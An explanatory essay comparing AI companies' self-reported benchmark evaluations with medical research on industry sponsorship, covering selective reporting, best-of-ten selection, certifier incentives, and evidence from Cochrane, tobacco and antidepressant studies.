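# Peer review and outside checks of AI companies' capability evaluations, compared with industry-funded research

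## Who tests AI models, and what peer review checks

Companies that develop AI models also test them and publish the results themselves. A test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation, and its result may be a score, a rank or a written judgement. Most of the familiar scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A company releasing a new model normally reports such scores in two documents that no journal editor reviews: a launch post on its website and a system card, which is a longer document on the model's tests and safety measures.

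*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of the weaknesses of benchmarks, describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new AI tools. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators also use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

Scientific journals have long had to deal with authors who stand to gain from their own findings. Their main safeguard is peer review, in which outside experts chosen by an editor assess a manuscript before publication. Whether peer review could discipline AI companies depends on whether the aim is to deter misleading claims, detect them, or get them corrected where readers of the original will notice. Success at one does not guarantee the others, since a fault that every specialist knows about can stay uncorrected on a website for years.

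### From the test to the headline

A developer that reports a score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, first has to choose that benchmark. Many coding benchmarks exist, and a developer can run as many as it likes without reporting the ones on which its model did badly. A launch post could accurately report eight benchmarks on which the model won and leave out twelve on which it lost.

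Benchmark scores also depend on the test setup, which includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on output length and scoring code. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has examined each of these choices. On SWE-bench Verified, the biggest effect came from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and operates it as an agent. Switching scaffolds changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. A company can tune a scaffold to its own model and truthfully report the resulting score. The programming interface can affect scores too. On tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

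Companies may also leave some tasks out of a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. That range is small, but companies often promote smaller gains in their launch posts.

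The setup affects scores less on simpler tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model and got averages from 74% to 80%, a range no wider than it got from repeated runs of a single setup. It also found that developers' published GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs. Concerns about setups therefore apply mostly to agentic tests, where the model works through many steps with tools.

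Giving a model more attempts can raise its score more than readers might expect. A model that solves a given problem half the time will solve it at least once in four independent tries about 94% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but a chart that shows the 94% beside a rival's single-try score misleads anyone who skips the footnote. Companies with more money can also pay for more attempts. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

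A company has more discretion over scoring when a second language model grades the answers than when software tests check whether code works, because the choice of grader can noticeably shift the score.

The company then chooses which rival models to compare against. It can omit the strongest one, use last year's version of a rival, or copy a competitor's published figure that came from a different scaffold. Scaffolds affect scores enough that copying a figure this way could by itself reverse a close ranking. Finally, the company decides which results go in the launch post's main chart and which go in an appendix to the system card, and it can make all these choices without writing anything false.

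A company can also benefit from putting little effort into a test. When the test measures a dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack, a weak setup makes the model look safer.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

In a first-party evaluation, the developer pays for its own tests, and only the developer can see every run. A third-party evaluation comes from a body that the developer neither owns nor controls. Some third parties work under paid contracts with the developer, while others, including nonprofits such as METR, take donations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, remain tied to the industry through billionaire donors, those donors' foundations and staff who move between evaluators and the industry.

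Third-party evaluators can also be businesses with shareholders. In November 2026, OpenAI announced the firm Goodfire as an embedded evaluator, meaning one with continuing access inside the company. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether that investment gives Anthropic any control over Goodfire.

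Commercial ranking firms usually publish their league tables free of charge. Their money comes from investors and from selling subscriptions and private testing to businesses, which can include the companies they rank. Academics are funded by salaries, grants and stipends. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how evaluators report their work, had two lead authors on stipends from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Some evaluators also receive gifts in kind. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, gave Epoch AI free credits for its comparison of model providers. Epoch AI disclosed this and stated that it kept full editorial control.

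Taxpayers fund government evaluators, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is the best documented. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tiers of pre-release testing. A light automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while the most intensive, which uses expert attackers and sometimes human trials, can take several weeks. The institute considers the science of evaluation too new for it to certify any model as safe.

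Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that developers give earlier or deeper access voluntarily. An evaluator who takes no money from a company may therefore still need its goodwill to get that access.

### What a peer reviewer sees

A manuscript goes first to an editor, who may reject it without consulting anyone. Under the policies it published in 2020, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) rejected more than half of its ordinary submissions at this stage, within two weeks on average. For the rest, the editor sought reports from at least two reviewers who worked at different institutions from each other and from the authors. A decision took 45 days on average, much longer than the AI Security Institute's light round of tests.

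Reviewers receive the manuscript and its supplementary files. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, makes editors responsible for giving reviewers everything relevant to the evaluation. But ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* leaves each journal to set its own rules on data. Reviewers do not normally receive the raw data, so they mostly judge the authors' account of their work. If the authors ran an analysis, disliked the result and left it out, a reviewer has little chance of knowing.

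A peer reviewer of an AI evaluation would likewise read the table of scores and the description of the test setup, while the model's actual answers and the logs of abandoned runs would stay with the company. Inspecting those records would be an audit, which is more intrusive and more expensive than peer review.

Editors can ask for much more than reviewers usually get. ICMJE encourages them to look at a study's protocol, statistical analysis plan and contracts. Some editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse the trial data before they accept a paper. PNAS may ask for the original data behind a suspicious image and reject the paper if the authors cannot produce them. Reviewers only advise; an editor may overrule them, and may reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts about its integrity arise.

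The label "peer reviewed" covers a wide range of practices. About a quarter of PNAS articles in 2020 came from academy members who chose their own reviewers, subject to rules on recent collaboration. Predatory journals charge a fee, accept nearly everything and often only pretend to review it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) acknowledges that the value of peer review is widely debated, and researchers have tested it in experiments.

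### The rules around the review

Journals handle much of the problem of authors' conflicts of interest outside the reviewers' reports. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Under ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, authors list such ties on a standard form, and deliberate omission counts as misconduct. The last of the form's 13 categories is a catch-all, which *Editors and Authors of Medical Journals Should Be Mindful* criticises as vague.

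The form covers ties outside the submitted work from the previous 36 months, according to *Declaration of competing interests*, guidance from EASE, an association of science editors. PNAS now uses 48 months. Bak-Coleman, who quotes the PNAS rule, calls such look-back periods standard practice, but surveys of journals only partly support that. *Public health journals' requirements for authors to disclose funding* found that 87% of 163 disclosure policies stated no period, and *Requirements of health policy and services journals for authors* found that only a quarter of 67 stated one.

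Journals also ask what the funder did. ICMJE wants each article to state the sponsor's role in study design, data collection and analysis, and writing, along with any restriction on submission. PLOS, whose journals extend beyond medicine, asks the same question under its *competing interests* policy. Where the sponsor has a financial stake, editors may ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and take responsibility for the analysis. ICMJE (2026) has since added a section on access, under which at least one academic author should have seen the primary data when academics work with outside partners.

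Disclosure of this kind would add little to a first-party AI evaluation, because readers already know, for example, that OpenAI employees work for OpenAI. It matters far more for third parties, whose ties readers cannot guess from the name on the report.

Trial registration creates a record before anyone knows the result, which disclosure cannot do. It is medicine's main form of preregistration, a public statement in advance of what researchers will test and how. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* recommends that journals consider a trial only if its organisers registered it, with at least 24 items of information, by the time the first patient consented to take part. The aim is to prevent selective reporting, in which researchers publish only the favourable results of the tests they ran, and registration at the time of submission is too late to do that.

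The rule changed behaviour quickly. According to *Clinical trial registration*, the largest registry held 13,153 trials before the editors' policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect. Those figures measure compliance, not whether the published results became more honest. They do show that editors could change an industry's behaviour because they controlled access to publication in their journals, which the industry wanted. Registration also provides a record to check manuscripts against. CU Anschutz's *ICMJE Journal Policies & ClinicalTrials.gov* (2022), advice from a US medical campus to its researchers, warns that journals often make this check and have sometimes declined to publish.

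Since July 2018, ICMJE journals have required authors to state in trial reports whether they will share data on individual patients. Authors can answer "no" but not "undecided," so the rule doesn't require them to share the data.

A journal keeps some control over a paper after publishing it. When a paper contains errors, ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) calls for a correction notice, a new version that details and dates the changes, and an archive of all earlier versions. Serious errors may lead to retraction, but the paper stays public and is clearly labeled as retracted. Readers should also have a way to submit criticism, and authors have a duty to answer substantial points. Corrections are for errors of fact, and ICMJE expressly excludes matters of debate. An editor could therefore object before publication to a chart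 that leaves out the strongest rival, but would struggle to demand a correction afterwards, because the chart contains no error of fact.

A launch post doesn't have to meet any of these journal norms. Laws against false advertising still apply to it, but no editor can make the company register its benchmark runs in advance, describe its part in choosing the comparisons, share its logs or keep the old chart online when it posts a new one. AI governance frameworks do little to make up for this. Staufer and colleagues examined 21, from statutes to companies' own policies, and found that only eight called for disclosure of matters such as how evaluators were selected and paid. The ICMJE has recommendations even for preprints, which are papers posted before any review. It advises authors to use archives that label preprints as unreviewed, require statements of funding and interests, and publish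 a notice with the reason if someone withdraws one.

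## Why a seller's true results can still mislead

Journal rules don't apply to launch posts, but economists have an old argument that buyers' suspicion could have much of the same effect. If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, the seller does best to disclose everything.

### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can say as little as they like but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six". If it held more, the seller would have written a higher number and charged more, so the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with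 no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well print the true number.

Grossman assumes a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, since such a seller has the most to gain from hiding things. Competition makes the result easier to reach, because sellers of good products disclose their quality to stand out.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. Buyers treat whatever he conceals as unfavourable, so he ends up disclosing everything that matters to them. If a buyer has time for only a few results, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Similarly, a customer who sees eight benchmark scores and knows that the company ran twenty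 similar benchmarks should assume that the model did no better on the other twelve than on the weakest of the eight.

Buyers have to be able to check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which an outsider can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A benchmark score is more like the diamond's weight. But Milgrom's result needs a stronger assumption, that buyers can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom called this assumption extreme and suggested studying cases where buyers cannot verify how many results a seller has, but left that problem to others.

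### When buyers cannot count the tests

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) traces the simplest explanation of how true results can mislead to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). In their models, a seller may or may not have a test result, and buyers know only the probability that the seller has one.

Suppose that sellers never lie, buyers reason perfectly, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have tested their product. Buyers can no longer infer a bad result from silence, because sellers who never tested are silent too. They value a silent seller's product at about 41. Sellers who tested and got less than 41 therefore keep quiet and sell for more than their product is worth, while untested products, which are worth 50 on average, sell for too little. If 90% of sellers have tested, this cut-off falls to 24. It reaches zero only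 when buyers are certain that every seller has a result.

Gao extends the idea to large datasets. A seller with plenty of data can drop unfavourable observations until the rest look like the complete results of a better product. Buyers know this and trust the reported results less, which hurts sellers who have a good product but little data. In AI, such a seller would be a small developer that could afford only a few test runs and reported them all. Sellers disclose everything again if buyers know how much data each seller collected.

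A public commitment to one test does not solve the problem if the seller can run more tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer places a medium-sized order when the public test leaves a 50% chance that the product is good, and a large order when the chance exceeds two-thirds. The seller can then run one more test and mention it only if the result is good. If buyers know how many extra tests the seller could run, the seller can prove that nothing is missing by showing them that many results. If they don't know, their suspicion can make even the public test less persuasive.

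A company with good results might therefore benefit from a limit on its own testing, if outsiders could enforce it. Preregistering one benchmark isn't enough, because readers also need to know what else the company ran. Medicine's experience suggests that enforcement will be difficult. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 clinical trials that owed results to US authorities met the one-year deadline.

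### The best of ten versions

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. It gives each version the same kind of 500-question test. Luck moves each score up or down, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest of the ten scores will average about 60 + 1.54 × 2.2, or 63.4%.

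The company can release that version and truthfully publish its score, even though the version is no better than the other nine. Companies have done something similar before launches by testing private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

Short tests make this easier. On a test with 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, the best score from ten versions would average 65.4%. To reach the same average on a 500-question test, the company would have to try about 100 versions.

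These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent, which is unlikely for ten versions of one model. Similar versions tend to get the same questions right, so a set of 500 questions that happens to suit one version probably suits them all. Luck that raises every score equally doesn't add to the gain from choosing the best one. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, that gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it disappears when the versions always give identical answers. The best score would average 62.4% with a correlation of 0.5 and 61.1% with a correlation of 0.9.

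The company can also gain by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a rival has an equally good model, and each company runs its model once on the same twenty benchmarks. Each should win about ten by luck. If the results are independent, the company has an 87% chance of winning at least eight, enough for a launch post showing eight wins and no losses. If it instead ran all ten versions on twenty benchmarks like the one above, it would have 200 scores to choose from, and the highest would average about 66% if the errors were independent.

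Real models also have different strengths, so a company that chooses which benchmarks to report can hide weaknesses as well as bad luck. If re-tested on 500 fresh questions, the lucky version would fall back to 60% on average. But if the model is really good at the eight benchmarks in the launch post, re-running those eight would confirm the company's scores without showing how the model does on the other twelve.

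A peer reviewer could calculate the 2.2-point error from the number of questions and might notice that a well-known benchmark was missing. But the reviewer wouldn't know about the nine discarded versions unless the company mentioned them. The reviewer could ask how many versions there were but would have to trust the answer.

A reader who knew how many results the seller chose from could correct for the selection. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that when errors follow a normal distribution, the best of a known number of results is more informative than one chosen at random. With some other distributions, selection always makes the evidence worse. In the example, the best-of-ten score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 for a single run, so subtracting 3.4 points from it gives a more precise estimate than a single run would.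 Uncertainty about the number of results tends to hurt the reader. Subtracting 3.4 points from every company's score would be unfair to a company that tested only one version.

One remedy is for the company to preregister how many versions it will test, on which benchmarks, and how it will pick the one it releases. An auditor with access to all the runs could then check whether the company followed the plan. The owner of a benchmark could keep the questions private and publish how many times each company submitted a model, so readers would not have to rely on the company's own count. A regulator could make further testing depend on the first results. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) describes a policy of this kind that leads the tester to disclose everything but results in more testing.

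People may test less if they must show every result. Di Tillio and colleagues find that someone who could forbid selection may prefer to allow it, because the chance to select encourages the researcher to gather more evidence. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) similarly finds that hidden testing can leave both the tester and the decision-maker better off. An AI company runs many tests during development just to find faults, and having to publish them all could discourage useful work. This would be less of a problem if the company had to publish only its results on benchmarks it planned to advertise, and had to name those benchmarks before running them.

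### Certifiers that sellers pay

Companies can also hire someone else to vouch for their products. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) finds that a certifier with no competitors would choose to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum, which can provide almost no information.

Suppose again that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers consider any product without a certificate worthless. A certifier that passes everything can then charge every seller up to 50, the average quality. Even a seller whose product is worth 3 will pay, because it would get nothing without a certificate. If the certifier published exact grades instead, sellers of poor products would gain little from being certified. The certifier's most profitable fee would still be 50, but only the better half of sellers would pay it, so it would earn an average of 25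 across all sellers. In practice, according to *Coarse Grades*, the product-safety certifier Underwriters Laboratory awards pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential.

This calculation treats the product's quality as fixed. An AI developer can improve its model, and would have less reason to do so if every model got the same certificate. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) examines a seller who chooses how good to make the product. In that case, the certifier's information raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

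Peer review could work fairly well against vague certificates. A reviewer would see that a report gave only a pass, could judge whether the standard was demanding, and could ask for the exact score. But the reviewer would not know how many other models the certifier had failed, if any, unless all of the certifier's verdicts were published.

Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, are more pessimistic, because the sellers in their model can shop around for ratings. A company that wants to sell an investment sees an agency's rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand this arrangement, while others take published ratings at face value.

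If honest rating agencies each mistake a bad investment for a good one 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the seller of a bad investment has a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two agencies and a 67% chance from five. Bolton and colleagues conclude that two honest agencies can serve the market worse than one because the seller publishes only the favourable rating, even though two ratings contain more information. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

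In the model, an agency inflates its ratings when the fee is worth more than the reputation it expects to lose. That is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

An AI company could likewise commission three evaluations and publish one. A reviewer would see a competent report by an honest evaluator, with no sign that the other two existed. Bolton and colleagues recommend that sellers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies publish every rating a seller commissions. Both measures are necessary because upfront fees reduce the incentive to inflate a rating but don't stop the seller from withholding a bad one. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to such fees in 2008. Bolton and colleagues also want oversight of methods, since an agency paid regardless of the result has less reason to do careful work.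 Another remedy is to have someone other than the seller assign the evaluator, which economists have tried with pollution auditors in India.

### Sponsors that choose among researchers

A sponsor can also shift a field without hiding any results, by choosing which researchers to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that doctors once prescribed widely to suppress irregular heartbeats. Researchers honestly disagreed about how to test them. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

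Drug companies funded the second approach. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies got involved. Robert Winkle, who had also favoured the quicker measure, lost his industry contracts after identifying potentially deadly side effects. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels, and their measure became standard even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

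Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers to show that this can happen even if no researcher is corrupted. The researchers compare two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher's method makes the treatments look better or worse than they are by a random amount. In every round, the researchers test the treatment they believe is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher. The most productive researchers are copied most often.

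A company then pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour the worse treatment. The money does not change anyone's method or judgement, but it makes the research community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants reduce that chance further. If all the researchers start with the same method, the company cannot select among them and the effect disappears.

Public funding made things worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. Public funding helped when the agency ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to fund.

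An AI company could do something similar by giving grants, free computing or early access to academics whose benchmarks happen to suit its models. The simulation shows only that the mechanism can work, and its numbers are a poor guide to the size of any effect in AI. The simulated researchers also never learn to distrust a colleague's method, as real researchers sometimes do.

Peer review is weakest here because every paper could be honest and complete. A funding statement would name the sponsor but not the researchers it had passed over, and the reviewer might also have trained in the favoured method. Preregistration and access to all the runs would not help, because nobody has hidden a run. Assigning evaluators would help only if whoever assigned them chose people who use different methods. For the heart drugs, a trial that counted deaths settled the question. A comparable test for AI would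 measure whether a model does useful work for its users, as well as its scores on the field's usual benchmarks.

### Whether buyers and rivals punish exaggeration

The argument for voluntary disclosure depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from what they aren't shown, but experiments suggest that many people do so only in part. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test in which senders communicated evidence to receivers, and some receivers partly neglected that the sender had selected it. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the people who played researchers always gained from being able to manipulate their samples.

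Economists also expect the threat of losing future business to deter sellers from exaggerating. Klein and Leffler (1981) made the classic case in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, customers pay more than the product costs to make, and the seller keeps quality high to protect those future profits. Legal scholars usually make the same assumption about certifiers, according to *Intermediaries Revisited*.

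AI companies have a lot to lose from reporting false scores. Customers can try a new model within minutes, and rivals have the skill and the motive to re-run a suspicious test. If a company claimed a score of 80% for a model that scores 60%, outsiders would probably catch it quickly.

The 3.4 points gained by picking the best of ten would be much harder to catch. A rival who re-tested the model on 500 fresh questions would typically get about 60%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, which is compatible with the published 63.4%. The rival would need about 1,600 fresh questions to have an 80% chance of showing a discrepancy. Reusing the original 500 would partly reproduce the original luck. Few customers would notice the difference between a model that solves 60 problems in 100 and one that solves 63.

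Punishment also has to come soon enough to matter, and AI companies often replace their models within months. Bolton and colleagues extend their economic model to two periods and find that a rating agency stays honest in the first only if its concern for profits in the second outweighs the chance of getting away with inflated ratings.

Rivals may also copy the practice instead of exposing it. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a case in which selection becomes a pure rat race. Readers expect selection and fully discount the results for it, so the researcher gains nothing from the extra tests but still has to pay for them. If every AI company reported its best of ten runs, the ranking could stay roughly fair even though every score was too high. A company that ran the test once and reported that score would then look 3.4 points worse than an equally good competitor.

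## How industry-funded studies compare with independent ones in medicine and public health

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies of how industry funding affects medical research, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Most look for sponsorship bias, the tendency of funded studies to favour the funder's product more often than independent studies do. Medicine suits this comparison because most trial reports name the funder and many trials within a field are similar enough to pool.

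### The Cochrane review

In 2017, Lundh and colleagues pooled the results of 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared drug or device studies that manufacturers had funded or run with studies they had not. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

The manufacturers' studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At these ratios, if half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, about 64% of the manufacturer's studies would report favourable results and 67% would draw favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four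 papers compared findings on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

These ratios measure only how often studies favour the product. Nineteen papers compared the size of the effects, but they reported their data too differently for the results to be pooled.

Cochrane has not replaced the 2017 edition, whose search for papers ended in 2015. The estimate had been fairly stable until then. The 2012 edition found a ratio of 1.32 for positive results, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a similar review of surgical trials.

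Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the manufacturers' studies used weaker methods. Standard risk-of-bias tools cover whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether researchers failed to report some of the outcomes they had measured. The manufacturers' studies did better on concealing who got which treatment, and the reviewers found no difference on the other items. They concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tools cannot explain.

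Peer reviewers judge manuscripts by much the same criteria as these tools. If the tools don't distinguish funded studies from independent ones, a reviewer who applied those criteria perfectly would have no more reason to object to the funded ones. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in a University of Sydney announcement that researchers had no validated way to detect these biases. The announcement lists several points at which a sponsor can influence a study, starting with the framing of the question. A trial that compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one can meet every criterion on the checklist.

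The tools may also miss problems they are meant to catch. Without the study's original plan, it is hard to judge whether authors left out an outcome, so finding no difference on that item is weak evidence that none exists.

In the manufacturers' studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of the manufacturers'. Reviewers should be able to catch this problem without extra records, since the manuscript contains both the results and the conclusions, but the gap was still there in published papers.

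The size of the bias seems to vary by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study. Among the studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. The evidence is more mixed in surgery, where five of 11 studies of sponsorship found an association with positive results and six did not, although most of the 11 used somewhat arbitrarily chosen samples.

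### Reviews of passive smoking

Research on tobacco allows a more direct look at peer review, because only some of the articles were peer reviewed. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 from medical databases and symposium proceedings. Two assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were trying to find out.

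Of the 106 reviews Barnes and Bero examined, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. In a regression that also included the article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only the authors' affiliation predicted the conclusion. The odds of concluding "not harmful" were 88.4 times as high for authors with industry ties as for those without.

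That figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* incorrectly reported that such authors were 88 times more likely to reach the conclusion. If 90% of one group and 10% of another reach a conclusion, the odds ratio is 81, but the first group is only nine times as likely to reach it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, though even the lower bound is a very strong association.

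The result for peer review is less certain than the result for affiliation. With 106 articles, the regression could have missed a modest benefit from peer review. It also excludes any manuscripts that reviewers kept from being published. Still, neither peer review nor article quality, as the assessors graded it, removed the link between authors' ties and their conclusions.

The regression can't show that funding changed anyone's views. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, much as drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods suited them. Either way, the effect on readers of the reviews would be similar.

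Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding source, according to the BMJ item, so journal readers often could not take it into account. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero describes the industry's main motive as generating controversy about the risks of its products. A published article can serve that purpose without persuading specialists, because the industry can cite it as evidence that scientists disagree.

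### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

With antidepressants, researchers could compare what companies published with what the same companies had told the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, so the FDA's files include trials that never appeared in a journal. Each trial's protocol must state in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company later submits its results and raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

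*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with any journal articles on the same trials. In the articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive.

Most of the gap came from 22 negative or questionable trials that were never published. Another 11 were published as if they had succeeded, although in each the drug had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome named in the protocol. Nine of those articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a favourable result on something else. Taken together, the published articles made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did.

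Turner, Cipriani and colleagues later repeated the analysis for four drugs the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022). The effect sizes in the table show each drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
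| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| – reported as such in a journal | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals reported about one in ten of the older negative trials accurately, and nearly half of the newer ones. Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for two of the four newer drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so the remaining problem may be due more to a few companies' decisions than to general practice. The numbers are small, and the exaggeration in the newer articles disappears with a narrower choice of doses.

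The two newer trials that were published as positive show how a reviewer could miss the problem. Both were negative, but one article combined them and used a different method of handling dropouts than the one the FDA treated as primary. The combined result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the separate, non-significant results appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Under the FDA's primary method, even the combined result would not have been significant.

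Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the 22 older trials or the journals had rejected them. Peer review could not have corrected articles that nobody submitted, but if journals rejected some trials for being negative, their selection added to the bias. Peer review failed more clearly with the 11 older trials that appeared as positive, since journals accepted those articles. A reviewer with the protocol could have noticed that the main outcome had changed.

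### Before and after registration

Trial registration was supposed to expose such changes. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit registration and a 2007 US law on reporting results with much of the improvement in the reporting of antidepressant trials, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused it anyway. Enforcement of the law was weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines still uncollected.

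Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, report a larger change. They looked at 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease from the NHLBI, the US government's institute for heart, lung and blood research. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

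Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing the trials. In addition, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the US registry opened in 2000, so registration could have restricted what those researchers reported but not how they first planned their trials.

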